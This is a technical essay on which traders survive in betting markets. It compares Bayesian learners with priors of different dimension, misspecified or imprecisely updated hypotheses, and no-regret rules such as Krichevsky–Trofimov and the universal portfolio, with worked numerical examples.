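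The second factor is the chance that $m$ tosses of a fair coin would produce exactly $n_2$ heads. If the states occur 50, 25 and 25 times in 100 rounds, that chance is 0.1123, so Una is $51 \times 0.1123 = 5.7$ times as rich as Dov. The first four figures in each row below are for counts equal to their expected values, and the last column is for counts that vary by chance.

| Rounds | Una's wealth relative to Dov's | Dov's share, if only these two trade | Informed trader's wealth relative to Una's | Informed trader's wealth relative to Dov's | Chance that Dov is ahead of Una |
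|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 14.9% | 8.0 | 46 | about 6% |
| 10,000 | 56 | 1.7% | 80 | 4,500 | about 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 564 | 0.18% | 798 | 450,000 | about 0.04% |

The approximate formula is accurate even at 100 rounds. Lattimore and Hutter give the determinant of the Fisher information for draws of this kind as one divided by the product of the true probabilities, which is 32 here. Dov's prior density is 2 everywhere, so when the counts match their expected values, the formula gives the informed trader a 45-fold lead over him. The exact figure is 46.

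All of Una's lead in the table comes from the split between the second and third states. She knows that these two states are equally likely, but Dov has to learn the split, and he gets evidence about it only in the half of the rounds when the first state does not occur. Both have to learn the probability of the first state, and with these counts that sets them back by exactly the same amount.

Dov forecasts well throughout. After 100 rounds with the expected counts, he gives the three states probabilities of 49.5%, 25.2% and 25.2%, all within half a percentage point of the truth. Lattimore and Hutter describe the same gap in data compression. A program needs about 15,000 bits to store 10,000 draws if it uses the true probabilities, and about 12 more if it uses Dov's forecasts.

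Chance can narrow Una's lead but hardly ever widens it. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the second state's count differs from half of $m$. For large $T$,

$$\frac{\text{Una's wealth}}{\text{Dov's wealth}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{T}{\pi}}\;e^{-z^2/2},$$

so the lead is greatest when the two counts are equal. On average, the factor $e^{-z^2/2}$ takes 0.5 off the log of the ratio, and after 100 rounds Una is more typically 3.5 times as rich as Dov. In a long enough run $z$ will reach any size you care to name, but by the law of the iterated logarithm it grows too slowly to cancel the factor of $\sqrt T$. So Dov's share tends to zero with probability one.

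Dov's wealth falls slowly relative to Una's. Cutting the ratio by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds. If a round were a trading day, 10,000 rounds would take about 40 years and a million would take about 4,000. If Dov's prior density had been a hundred times as high near the truth, he would have stayed ahead of Una for about 31,000 rounds.

Small differences in other respects, such as patience, can also outweigh the difference in dimension. The advantage of patience grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as Blume and Easley observe, while the disadvantage of an extra parameter grows only with the logarithm of that number. If Dov saved 0.01% more of his wealth than Una in each round, he would overtake her after about 48,000 rounds and eventually drive her out.

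### If the smaller space leaves out the truth

Suppose the true probabilities are instead 50%, 26% and 24%. Una is now misspecified. The nearest model she considers has a relative entropy of 0.0004, and she loses that much log-wealth per round for as long as the betting lasts. Dov loses more at first because he has to estimate a second parameter, so Una leads early on. In a typical run she is about seven times as rich as Dov after 1,250 rounds. They are level after about 8,600, and after 100,000 she has less than a trillionth of his wealth.

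Blume and Easley show that the learner with more parameters vanishes if the truth lies in the smaller space. They also show that if the truth lies outside that space, the learner with fewer parameters vanishes, except possibly for a set of truths to which the other learner's prior gives probability zero.

Every Bayesian expects to survive with probability one. Una wins only if the last two states are exactly equally likely, and Dov's prior gives that probability zero. Before the betting starts, he is therefore certain that Una will lose everything to him, and she is equally certain that he will lose everything to her.

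Exact restrictions are plausible in some cases, such as when a die is symmetrical or one toss has no effect on the next. Elsewhere they may be rare, since two probabilities found in nature are unlikely to be exactly equal. A learner who imposes a restriction that is only nearly true still has an advantage, but a temporary one. When the probabilities of the last two states differed by two percentage points, the advantage lasted 8,600 rounds. If they differed by 0.2 points, the loss from Una's error would be a hundred times smaller, and she would stay ahead for more than a million rounds.

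### Where the penalty comes from

Dov could keep his second parameter and still avoid ruin if he used Mia's prior. Mia puts half of her prior on Una's assumption that the last two states are equally likely. She spreads that half as Una does and the other half as Dov does, so her probability for any sequence is the average of theirs. The bound that applied to Cleo therefore applies to Mia too. If Mia, Una and Dov start with equal wealth, Mia's log-wealth never trails Una's or Dov's by more than 0.69, whatever the true probabilities are.

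If the states have probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%, Mia's posterior for the smaller space rises from 50% to 85% after 100 rounds and 98% after 10,000, again with the counts at their expected values. When all three learners bet against each other, Una ends up with two thirds of the wealth and Mia with one third, while Dov's share falls to zero. If the true probabilities are 50%, 26% and 24%, Una's share falls to zero instead, and Dov ends up with two thirds and Mia with one third.

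Mia can average over even infinitely many model sizes, and her loss relative to a specialist in any one of them stays bounded. But this averaging does not let her survive against a trader who knows the exact probabilities. Her lump of prior probability on Una's space keeps her within a constant factor of Una, but Una falls behind the informed trader without limit. To survive against that trader, Mia would need a lump on the exact point (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

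So the penalty depends on how much prior probability lies close to the truth, and the number of parameters matters only insofar as it affects that probability. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a learner has a continuous parameter but incurs no growing penalty, because the predictions change only when the parameter crosses a whole number. Similarly, a dial might turn smoothly but select one of ten coins. A learner who considers every position of the dial equally likely loses at most log 10, since a tenth of the dial selects the true coin.

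They also work out cases between a step and an ordinary smooth dependence. Suppose the chance of heads is $0.7+x^3$, the true value of $x$ is zero, and the learner spreads her prior evenly over $x$. Values of $x$ near zero all give nearly the same chance of heads, so the band of values that predict nearly as well as the truth narrows more slowly, and by their formula she loses about $\frac16\log T$ instead of $\frac12\log T$. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) explains that in models such as neural networks, where different parameters can give the same predictions, a number called the learning coefficient replaces half the dimension.

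A finite list of hypotheses counts as having dimension zero. Easley and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a continuous prior therefore does not survive against one whose finite prior includes the truth, just as she does not survive against an informed trader. In this respect she does no better than many no-regret learners, whose regret also grows with the logarithm of time.

However, the difference between a finite list and a continuous prior can take a very long time to appear. Suppose a learner divides her prior equally among the 999 biases 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 99.9%, and bets on the 70% coin. After 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, she and a learner with an evenly spread continuous prior each have about 1/87 of Ana's wealth. So few tosses cannot distinguish 70% from 69.9% or 70.1%, so the gaps in her list make no difference. They begin to matter after about a million tosses.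 From then on, her posterior settles on the true bias and her loss stops growing. After 100 million tosses with 70% heads, she has 1/999 of Ana's wealth, and the learner with the continuous prior has about 1/8,700.

### The Bayesian information criterion

Statisticians who have to choose between models of different sizes face the same trade-off. A model with more parameters always fits past data at least as well as a smaller model contained in it, so fit alone would favour the largest model on offer. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz proposed subtracting a penalty for each parameter, and choosing the model with the highest value of

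$$\log P_{\hat\theta}-\frac d2\log T .$$

This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which textbooks often multiply by −2 so that the best model has the lowest score. Schwarz derived it from the integral over parameters used above, keeping only the terms that grow with the amount of data. A learner's BIC score therefore differs from her log-probability for the data by an amount that stays bounded as the data grow, and the difference between two learners' scores approximates the log of their wealth ratio.

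The constants that BIC omits can matter. If the second and third states have occurred equally often, Una and Dov fit the data equally well, so BIC implies a wealth ratio of $\sqrt T$ in Una's favour. After 100 rounds that is 10, but the exact ratio is 5.7. BIC overstates the ratio by a factor of about 1.8 however long the betting continues.

This occasionally changes which learner comes out ahead. If the counts after 100 rounds are 50, 32 and 18, Dov's best-fitting model has a log-probability 1.99 higher than Una's. The penalty for his extra parameter is 2.30, so Una's model has the better BIC, but Dov is 1.2 times as rich as Una. BIC and relative wealth seldom disagree for long, because the gap between the learners grows with $\log T$ if the smaller space contains the truth and in proportion to $T$ if it does not. Either gap eventually exceeds any constant.

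BIC is a rule for picking one model, but Mia can average over both. If she instead bet everything on the model with the better score, she would sometimes be wrong in the early rounds. Averaging avoids that risk and leaves her log-wealth at most 0.69 below that of whichever learner turns out to have the right space.

### Massari's correction

Theorem 8 in Blume and Easley's 2006 article is false, as Massari showed with a counterexample in 2013. The theorem compares traders by their total forecast error over all the rounds so far. Each round's error is the relative entropy of the trader's forecast for the next state. The theorem implies that a trader will vanish if their total exceeds another trader's by an amount that grows without limit.

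*Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari 2017) gives another example of what goes wrong. Two states are equally likely. One trader always gives the first state a probability of 1/3, and another always gives it 2/3. A third trader copies whichever of them is richer, and forecasts 1/2 when they are tied. His forecast is exactly right at ties and as wrong as theirs in all other rounds. Each tie adds 0.059 to each of their accumulated errors and nothing to his. With probability one there are infinitely many ties, so by Theorem 8 the copier should take over the market.

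The copier vanishes because he loses wealth relative to the leader at every tie. At a tie he puts half of his money on each state, but one of the other two traders has put 2/3 on the state that occurs and becomes the new leader. The copier's wealth relative to the leader's therefore falls by a quarter. He then makes the same bets as the leader until the next tie, so he never recovers the loss. The first 100 rounds contain about eight ties on average, and eight ties leave him with a tenth of the leader's wealth.

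The two fixed traders together beat the copier for good, because one of them is always in the lead. Comparing him with one competitor at a time doesn't show this, because whenever one fixed trader has a long run of good luck, the copier shares in it and pulls far ahead of the other, so neither beats him for good alone. Blume and Easley later showed that the survival conditions in their earlier papers, including the 2006 one, were necessary but not sufficient.

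Massari's own condition compares each trader with the whole market. Let $P_i$ be the probability that trader $i$ gave to the sequence of states so far, and let $g_j$ be any fixed positive weights that sum to one. If all the traders are equally patient, trader $i$ vanishes if and only if

$$\frac{P_i(s_1,\dots,s_T)}{\sum_j g_j\,P_j(s_1,\dots,s_T)}\to0$$

with probability one. The denominator is the probability that a Bayesian would give to the sequence if she treated the traders' beliefs as her list of hypotheses. With logarithmic utility the condition follows at once, because a trader's wealth share is exactly this ratio times her weight, if the weights are the starting shares. Massari proved it for any finite number of traders with other attitudes to risk, in complete markets whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. He did so by showing that the price of a claim on a whole sequence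 always stays within fixed multiples of the denominator, apart from discounting. If traders differ in patience, each one's probability has to be multiplied by her discount factor once for every round.

According to Massari, Theorem 8 can mislead only where the gap between two traders' log-probabilities grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The gap between learners of different dimensions grows that slowly, so Theorem 8 could not reliably establish the dimension result. The result doesn't need the theorem, because Clarke and Barron's formula approximates the probability a learner gives to the whole sequence, which determines her wealth, rather than a sum of expected one-round errors. Una and Dov's case doesn't even need an approximation. The exact ratio of Una's probability to Dov's grows without limit, so Dov vanishes by Massari's condition too. Massari's 2017 paper cites the dimension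 result without disputing it.

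## A slightly wrong list of hypotheses against a learner that needs no list

A Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses survives in the market only if one of them is exactly right. Computer scientists have developed learning rules that need no such list and have guarantees that hold for any sequence of states. In an article first posted in February 2025, Easley and colleagues worked out who survives when the two kinds of learner bet against each other. If the Bayesian's list includes the truth, the other learner vanishes. Otherwise the Bayesian eventually vanishes, though this can take a very long time if the error is small.

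### Learning without a list

A no-regret learner is defined by the guarantee that its regret per round tends to zero. *Agentic Markets* (2025) explains that this guarantee can be made to hold even against an adversary who chooses the payoffs after studying the learner's method.

Krichevsky and Trofimov gave a very simple rule of this kind for coin tosses. If Nora uses it, then after $k$ heads in $T$ tosses she puts a fraction $(k+\tfrac12)/(T+1)$ of her wealth on heads and the rest on tails. She starts at one half, moves to three quarters if the first toss lands heads, and from then on stays close to the share of heads so far. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) writes the same rule as a net bet at even odds, where she stakes a fraction $|\text{heads}-\text{tails}|/(T+1)$ of her wealth on whichever side has come up more often.

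Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, from 1991, extends the idea to two assets with any positive returns. It divides the money among all fixed mixes of the two assets and lets each part grow. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the guarantee for this method, which applies to Nora's rule as a special case:

$$\text{regret after } T \text{ rounds}\;\le\;\tfrac12\log(T+1)+\log 2 .$$

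After a million tosses, Nora's regret is therefore at most 7.6, or less than 0.00001 per round, whatever the sequence. No other method could guarantee much less. In 1987 Shtarkov calculated the lowest regret that any method can guarantee for a known number of coin tosses, as *Tight Concentrations and Confidence Sequences from the Regret of Universal Portfolio* (2021) recounts, and over a long run it is about $\tfrac12\log T+0.23$. Simpler methods have weaker guarantees. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the bet a little after each toss in the direction that would have earned more, guarantees only that regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$.

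Nora never calculates a posterior, but she bets exactly as a Bayesian would with a continuous prior that is densest near 0 and 1 (the Jeffreys prior for a coin). Easley and colleagues point out that exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, makes the same bets with one choice of settings as a Bayesian like Una, whose prior is evenly spread. So a contest between a Bayesian and a no-regret learner is often a contest between two Bayesians, one with a short list of hypotheses and the other with a prior spread over all possible values.

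Una and Nora differ mainly on extreme sequences. If 1,000 tosses all land heads, Una's regret is 6.9 and Nora's is 4.0. On a 70% coin, their wealth falls relative to Ana's at the same rate. If they bet only against each other on that coin, both survive, and in an average run Una holds about 59% of the wealth and Nora 41%.

### Why logarithmic regret can mean extinction

The difference between two traders' regrets determines the ratio of their wealth, so regret also determines each trader's share. If $R_i$ is trader $i$'s regret after $T$ rounds, her share is

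$$r_i(T)=\frac{1}{\sum_j \frac{r_j(0)}{r_i(0)}\,e^{R_i-R_j}} .$$

If her regret exceeds some competitor's by an amount that grows without limit, one term in the sum goes to infinity and her share goes to zero. If her regret stays within a constant of every competitor's, the sum stays finite and she survives. This is Easley and colleagues' theorem on regret and survival, which uses the stricter definition of survival. The theorem sets no fixed threshold for regret, because whether a learner survives with a given regret depends on the regret of her competitors in that market.

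Nora's regret grows like $\tfrac12\log T$. Tom's three hypotheses include the 70% coin, so his regret never exceeds Ana's by more than log 3. If Tom and Nora start with equal wealth, Nora has 7% of their combined wealth after 1,000 tosses with 700 heads. After a million tosses with 700,000 heads, she has 0.24%, even though her regret per round has fallen to 0.000007, which is almost perfect learning by the usual standard in computer science.

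Constant factors also matter. A trader whose regret grows like $\log T$ vanishes against one whose regret grows like $\tfrac12\log T$, as Dov did against Una. Computer scientists often write both rates as $O(\log T)$ and treat them as equally good.

Nora does much better if no trader in the market has bounded regret. She keeps or increases her share against traders whose regret grows at least as fast as hers.

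### When the list misses the truth

Gus's list differs from Tom's by one number. He considers 80%, 71% and 60% heads. The coin still lands heads 70% of the time, so his posterior settles on 71%, the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy. From then on he loses an average of 0.00024 in log-wealth per round relative to Ana, and his total regret grows in proportion to $T$. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than $T$ by definition, so the gap between their regrets grows without limit and Gus vanishes. Easley and colleagues prove this for any finite list that omits the truth and any no-regret learner.

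In a typical run, Gus is about seven times as rich as Nora after 2,000 tosses, because she is still learning what he assumed almost correctly. They are equally rich after about 14,000 tosses, and after 100,000 he has a few billionths of her wealth.

Some Bayesians would do better if they did not learn. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a trader gives probability one half each to its being a 60% coin and an 80% coin. Her first forecast is exactly right, at 70%. But as she updates, her posterior moves toward the 60% coin, which has the smaller relative entropy with respect to the true coin. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, she is 99.9% sure of 60%, and her forecast is off by ten percentage points. As Easley and colleagues observe, a Bayesian with a finite list can forecast a mixture of her hypotheses while she is learning, but she eventually settles on one of them, even if a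 mixture would be more profitable.

They also simulated a million rounds of betting between a Bayesian with an error in her list of hypotheses and a UCB learner. After a brief initial phase, the UCB learner used the true probabilities almost all the time, and its share of wealth approached one. They plotted the first 10,000 rounds separately. These rounds fall within the early period when a nearly accurate Bayesian may still hold a significant share.

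However, the UCB learner in this simulation also had a list of hypotheses, and it included the true one. The result therefore shows the value of one correct hypothesis more than the value of needing no list. If UCB had used the Bayesian's list, it too would have settled on a false hypothesis and had linear regret.

### How long a small error takes to matter

Let $e$ be the distance between the true probabilities and the nearest hypothesis on the list. For a coin, $e$ is the error in the chance of heads. With more states, it is half the sum of the absolute errors, or the total variation distance. Easley and colleagues estimated how long a trader who has already settled on that hypothesis can stay level with various competitors.

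The estimate starts from Pinsker's inequality, by which the relative entropy is at least $2e^2$. If $R$ is the informed trader's expected regret, the inaccurate trader's expected regret after $\tau$ rounds is at least $R+2e^2\tau$. Suppose the competitor's regret stays at some constant $C$. The inaccurate trader falls behind once his own regret exceeds $C$, which happens no later than

$$\tau=\frac{C-R}{2e^2} .$$

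Halving the error therefore quadruples this upper limit. A competitor whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ catches up with the inaccurate trader when $2e^2\tau$ is about $\sqrt\tau$, so $\tau$ is of order $1/e^4$.

For a competitor with logarithmic regret, Easley and colleagues give a bound of order $1/e^3$. It is correct but loose. The two traders are level when $2e^2\tau$ is about $c\log\tau$, and this can be written as $\tau=c_1\exp(c_2e^2\tau)$ for some constants. An exponential is larger than any single term of its series, so replacing it by the cubic term gives

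$$\tau\ge \frac{c_1(c_2e^2\tau)^3}{6},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \tau\le\sqrt{\frac{6}{c_1c_2^3}}\;\frac{1}{e^3} .$$

The fourth-power term gives $1/e^{8/3}$ instead, and with higher powers the exponents approach 2. Solving the equation directly gives a time of order $\frac{1}{e^2}\log\frac1e$, which is only slightly longer than the time against a competitor with constant regret.

The table applies these estimates to the 70% coin. The inaccurate trader believes the chance of heads is 70% plus the error, and he has paid nothing to reach that belief. (Gus paid log 3 to settle on 71%, so Nora caught up with him after 14,000 tosses instead of 19,000.)

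| Error in the chance of heads | Level with a competitor whose regret is log 3 above Ana's | Level with Nora | Level with a competitor whose regret is $\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 39 rounds | 64 rounds | 1,200 rounds |
| 1 point | 4,600 rounds | 19,000 rounds | 17 million rounds |
| 0.1 points | 460,000 rounds | 3 million rounds | 180 billion rounds |

The error shrinks by a factor of ten between the last two rows, and the time against Nora grows by a factor of about 156. Under the $1/e^3$ bound, the time could have grown by a factor of 1,000.

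These are times at which average log-wealth is equal, and chance can make the actual date much earlier or later. They also depend on the competitor's actual regret, which may be well below the worst-case bound that an algorithm guarantees. Easley and colleagues describe estimating that regret in real markets as an open problem.

### Small errors in updating

A Bayesian can also fail with the truth on her list if she applies Bayes' rule imprecisely. Take Cleo, who considers a 70% coin and a 60% coin, and let $z_t$ be the log of her odds for the true one. An exact update adds the log-likelihood ratio $\ell_t$ of the latest toss, which is log(7/6) for heads and log(3/4) for tails. Easley and colleagues study a learner with a "trembling hand", whose update is

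$$z_t=(1-\eta_t)\,z_{t-1}+(1+\eta_t)\,\ell_t ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ with equal probability. In some rounds she gives slightly too much weight to the new toss and too little to her existing beliefs, and in others she does the reverse. The errors average zero.

The errors in the weight on old beliefs do not cancel out, because they multiply. One error of $+\eta$ and one of $-\eta$ together multiply the old log-odds by $(1-\eta)(1+\eta)=1-\eta^2$, which is less than one. If $\eta$ is 10%, the weight on any past toss halves about every 138 rounds in a typical run. Cleo gradually forgets her evidence, so her posterior never settles on the truth, and from time to time a run of unlucky tosses makes her doubt it again. Easley and colleagues conclude that she has linear regret for any $\eta$ above zero and vanishes against any no-regret learner.

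Cleo fails to survive only because the weight on old beliefs fluctuates. If the weight on the new toss were the only one that fluctuated, the evidence for the true hypothesis would keep accumulating and Cleo would survive.

The theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors, but the losses shrink extremely fast as $\eta$ decreases. If we approximate the log-odds by a diffusion, Cleo with 10% errors favours the false hypothesis in about 3.5% of rounds and loses somewhat less than 0.001 in log-wealth per round. With 1% errors, she favours it in less than one round in a trillion. Her regret still grows linearly, but too slowly to detect within the lifetime of any actual market.

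### When the true probabilities change

All the results so far assume that the true model never changes. Easley and colleagues give an example in which it changes once. A coin lands heads 75% of the time for the first two thirds of the rounds and 25% of the time for the last third. The Bayesian's list contains exactly these two biases, with equal starting odds.

Over the first 2,000 of 3,000 rounds, she becomes overwhelmingly sure of the 75% coin. After the change, her log-odds fall as fast, on average, as they rose, so she would need another 2,000 rounds to return to equal odds, but only 1,000 remain. She bets on the wrong coin in all of them, losing an average of 0.55 in log-wealth per round, and ends up about 550 behind a trader who knew when the change would come. If the total number of rounds doubles and the change still comes two thirds of the way through, her loss also doubles, so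 her regret is linear in the number of rounds.

In the same market, Nora would end up about 195 ahead of the Bayesian in log-wealth but about 355 behind the trader who knew of the change. Her guarantee compares her with the best *fixed* bet, which here puts 58% on heads every round, and a fixed bet is a poor standard when the coin changes.

The loss is linear because the change comes later as the number of rounds increases. If the change always came after round 2,000 and the betting continued forever, the Bayesian would eventually recover, with a total loss of about 1,100. She would then survive even by the stricter definition, but with a share of about $10^{-477}$.

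### Keeping every hypothesis alive

Easley and colleagues propose two repairs. The first keeps any hypothesis from becoming so improbable that the learner cannot return to it quickly. After each update in round $t$, she adds $1/t^2$ to the probability of every hypothesis and rescales. With $K$ hypotheses and an ordinary updated probability $\tilde\lambda_k$ for hypothesis $k$, the new probability is

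$$\lambda_k=\frac{\tilde\lambda_k+t^{-2}}{1+K\,t^{-2}} .$$

When the coin changes after round 2,000, the learner still gives the 25% coin a probability of about one in four million, while an ordinary Bayesian would give it about $e^{-1100}$. The learner needs only about 28 tosses to overcome odds of four million to one.

Easley and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner's regret relative to a trader who knows in advance when the changes will happen grows only like $\log T$ if the true model changes a fixed number of times among the hypotheses on the list, and stays bounded if it never changes. The additions have to shrink for this to work, because a fixed addition would keep her forecasts permanently wrong.

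Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, had already analysed this kind of rule. They treat the learner as a Bayesian whose hypotheses are entire schedules, such as "the 75% coin until round 2,000 and the 25% coin afterwards". Each round, the schedule switches with a probability that shrinks over time. Adding $1/t^2$ to equal starting probabilities amounts to a particular choice of switching probabilities, and their method then gives a bound for every sequence of states, without the words "with high probability":

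$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\log K+\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\log\!\left(1+\frac{K}{i^2}\right)+2\sum_{j}\log t_j ,$$

where the $t_j$ are the rounds after which the true hypothesis changes. With two hypotheses, the first two terms add up to 2.95. A change after round 2,000 adds 15.2, so the learner can never trail the trader who knew the date by more than 18.2. The ordinary Bayesian trailed by 550.

The additions can be improved. Koolen and de Rooij suggest a switching probability that shrinks only a little faster than $1/t$, which reduces the bound in this example from 18.2 to about 14.1. If the probability shrank as slowly as $1/t$, their bound would grow with $\log t$ even when the coin never changed.

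This repair does not help Gus. If the true probability is not on the list, every hypothesis the repair preserves is false, and the learner's regret can still grow linearly.

### Switching to a no-regret rule

The second repair is meant for that problem. The learner bets as a Bayesian but also calculates what a no-regret rule would have earned. If her log-wealth falls far enough behind the rule's, she switches to the rule and never switches back. The gap that triggers the switch after $t$ rounds is

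$$b_t=L\sqrt{2t\log\!\left(\frac{\pi^2t^2}{6\,\delta\,\lambda_{\min}}\right)},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability on her list, $\delta$ is the risk of a mistaken switch that she will accept, and $L=\log(1/\Delta)$ if no bet ever puts less than a fraction $\Delta$ of wealth on any state.

Easley and colleagues choose $\delta=1/T$ for a market that lasts $T$ rounds. If the truth is on the list, the learner stays Bayesian with probability at least $1-1/T$, and her expected regret exceeds the ordinary Bayesian's by at most $L$. For any sequence of states, her regret exceeds that of the no-regret rule by at most $b_T+L$. This bound grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so she has no regret per round in the long run even if her list is wrong.

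The threshold has to be high enough that bad luck rarely triggers a switch, so a trader whose wealth compounds can lose a lot of it before she switches. Suppose her hypotheses are 80%, 60% and 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the market lasts a million rounds, and no bet puts less than 20% on either side. She settles on 60% and loses 0.0216 in log-wealth per round. She doesn't switch until about round 460,000, when her log-wealth is nearly 10,000 below that of the no-regret rule. Her regret per round then falls towards zero, but she never recovers the lost wealth.

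With logarithmic utility, she has a simpler remedy. She can give half her money to a Bayesian manager and half to one who follows the no-regret rule, and never move any between them. Koolen and de Rooij's basic bound for mixtures, the same argument used for Cleo, shows that her log-wealth is never more than log 2 (about 0.69) below the better manager's. This holds for any sequence, and she needs no threshold and doesn't have to know the number of rounds. When the list is right, the guarantee is also at least as good as the one for switching, because $L$ is at least log 2 in any market with two or more states.

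The one advantage of switching is that a learner whose list is right will almost certainly never switch, and so keeps all her wealth, while an equally divided fund ends up with only half as much. A learner can reduce this loss by dividing the fund unequally. If she gives 99% to the Bayesian, she loses at most 0.01 in log wealth when the list is right and trails the no-regret rule by at most 4.6 when it is wrong.

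A divided fund can still be slow to shift toward the better forecaster. Nora forecasts better than Gus from about round 2,000, but a fund divided equally between them holds more than half its wealth with Gus until about round 14,000, because Nora first has to make up her early losses. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) named this delay the catch-up phenomenon and proposed averaging over schedules that switch between models. For Gus and Nora, switching at the best moment would gain only about 1.9 in log-wealth, less than the fund would lose by allowing for a switch at an unknown date. The gain can be much larger when the better model has many parameters and takes a long time to learn them.

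### Log utility, price-taking and compounding

Easley and colleagues assume that traders care about the logarithm of wealth, ignore their own effect on prices, and reinvest what they win. The first assumption matters least for survival, because Massari's condition also covers traders with other attitudes to risk. But those traders don't bet in proportion to their beliefs, so the regret of their bets doesn't measure the accuracy of their forecasts.

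Ignoring one's effect on prices is harder to justify for the winners, who end up owning nearly the whole market. Suppose Ana holds almost all the wealth, Ben holds the rest, and she wants to maximise the expected growth of her share in the next round. If she allows for her effect on the price, her best bets are proportional to the geometric mean of her belief and his, which puts 65% on heads instead of 70%. She still gains on Ben, about three quarters as fast as when she ignores that effect. Against Nora, the same calculation would give Ana half Nora's error. Losses grow with the square of the error, so Nora would still vanish. A trader who planned more than one round ahead might bet differently.

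Nora's total regret of about 7 after a million rounds leaves her with a tiny share mainly because her losses compound, with each one reducing the wealth she can bet in every later round. For an advertising algorithm that receives the same budget every day, losses add up instead of multiplying, and an average loss of 0.0007% of the budget per round would hardly affect its results. Regret per round, the usual standard in computer science, is the right one in that setting, and Gus's small but permanent error would be harmless there too.

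## Contests in which no learner has the true model

Gus lost to Nora in the long run because her rule can approach any bias of the coin. Often, though, every trader in a market has a list of hypotheses that omits the truth. A Bayesian can then lose to someone who has the same list but updates more slowly, and market prices can be more accurate than any hypothesis on the list.

### The nearest hypothesis

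Gus's posterior settled on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in relative entropy. This happens with any finite list of hypotheses and independent tosses, unless two hypotheses tie for nearest. Shalizi (2009) studied infinite sets of hypotheses and data in which each state can depend on earlier ones, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*. Let $h(\theta)$ be the log-wealth per round that hypothesis $\theta$ loses in the long run, and $h_{\min}$ the lowest such loss the prior's support allows. Under his conditions, the posterior density at $\theta$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-T(h(\theta)-h_{\min})}$.

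Infinite sets of hypotheses need extra conditions because they can contain hypotheses that fit the past perfectly but are useless for predicting the future. For any sequence observed so far, such a set can include a hypothesis that predicted it exactly and predicts that it will repeat forever. That prediction soon fails, but by then another hypothesis of the same kind fits the longer record. If the prior gives such hypotheses too much weight, they can dominate the posterior indefinitely.

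Shalizi's conditions turn out to be too weak, although this doesn't affect learners with a finite list of hypotheses. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, found a gap in the proof that the posterior settles on the nearest hypotheses, disproved a theorem about how fast it does so, and proved new results under different conditions. In the counterexample, a learner predicts tosses of a fair coin and considers every bias from 25% to 75%, but her prior density falls to zero extremely fast near 50%. If the density is proportional to $\exp(-|\theta-\tfrac12|^{-4})$, her forecast will probably still be about ten percentage points off after a million tosses.

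A learner can leave the true model out of her prior without suffering a permanent loss per round. In one of Shalizi's examples, the data are 0s and 1s, and the 1s come only in blocks of even length. The learner considers every model in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous symbols and both symbols always have positive probability. No such model is right, because a block can be longer than any fixed memory. But models with longer memories predict better, so her posterior keeps moving towards them, and her loss per round tends to zero. She never concludes that a single 1 between two 0s is impossible, and her share of wealth would still tend to zero against a trader who knew the rule.

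### Why a mixture can do better

Ida, the trader from the previous section, divides her prior equally between a 60% coin and an 80% coin. She eventually settles on 60%, although the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The 60% hypothesis loses 0.0216 per round and the 80% hypothesis loses 0.0282, a difference so small that luck can outweigh it for a long time. After 1,000 tosses there is about a one in three chance that she favours 80%, and after 10,000 tosses the chance is still 7%.

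A formula shows why her initial mixture was more accurate than either hypothesis. For any weights $w_k$ and mixture forecast $\bar p=\sum_k w_kp_k$,

$$I_q(\bar p)=\sum_k w_k I_q(p_k)-\sum_k w_k\sum_s q_s\log\frac{\bar p_s}{p_k(s)} .$$

The first term on the right is the average loss of the hypotheses. The second measures how much their forecasts differ and is never negative. With equal weights on 60% and 80%, both terms are 0.0249, so the mixture's loss is zero. Shalizi, who credits the argument to Scott Page, concludes that hypotheses that make different mistakes can help as much as hypotheses that make smaller ones.

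Bayes' rule ignores that second term. Each toss multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it, regardless of the current mixture. Shalizi points out that this is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, with hypotheses as types of organism and the probabilities they assigned to the latest state as fitness. The fittest type takes over, even if a mixed population would forecast better. Ida's fund has the same problem, because she never moves money between her two managers. If she rebalanced it to an equal split after every toss, she would always bet 70% on heads and match Ana.

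### Under-reacting to evidence

Sam has Ida's list and the same equal prior, but after each toss he moves only a fraction $u$ of the way from his old probabilities to the ones Bayes' rule prescribes:

$$w_k^{\text{new}}=(1-u)\,w_k+u\,\frac{w_k\,p_k(s)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(s)} .$$

Sam would be a Bayesian if $u$ were 1, but here $u$ is 0.1. If the first toss lands heads, Ida's probability for the 80% coin rises from 50% to 57.1%, while Sam's rises to 50.7%.

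Sam never reaches Ida's conclusion. His rule is equivalent to a fund in which each manager bets a tenth of her money on her own belief and the rest on the fund's overall forecast. Suppose the manager who believes the chance of heads is 60% holds nearly all the money, so the overall forecast is close to 60%. The other manager, who believes it is 80%, then bets as if it were 62%. That is closer to the true 70%, so her share grows. If she held nearly all the money instead, the first manager would bet as if the chance were 78%, and the first manager's share would grow. The shares therefore hover around the point where the overall forecast is 70%.

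Sam's forecast is usually within two or three percentage points of the truth. In the long run he loses about $0.012u$, or 0.0012, per round, about 6% of Ida's loss. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, he is about a billion times as rich as Ida.

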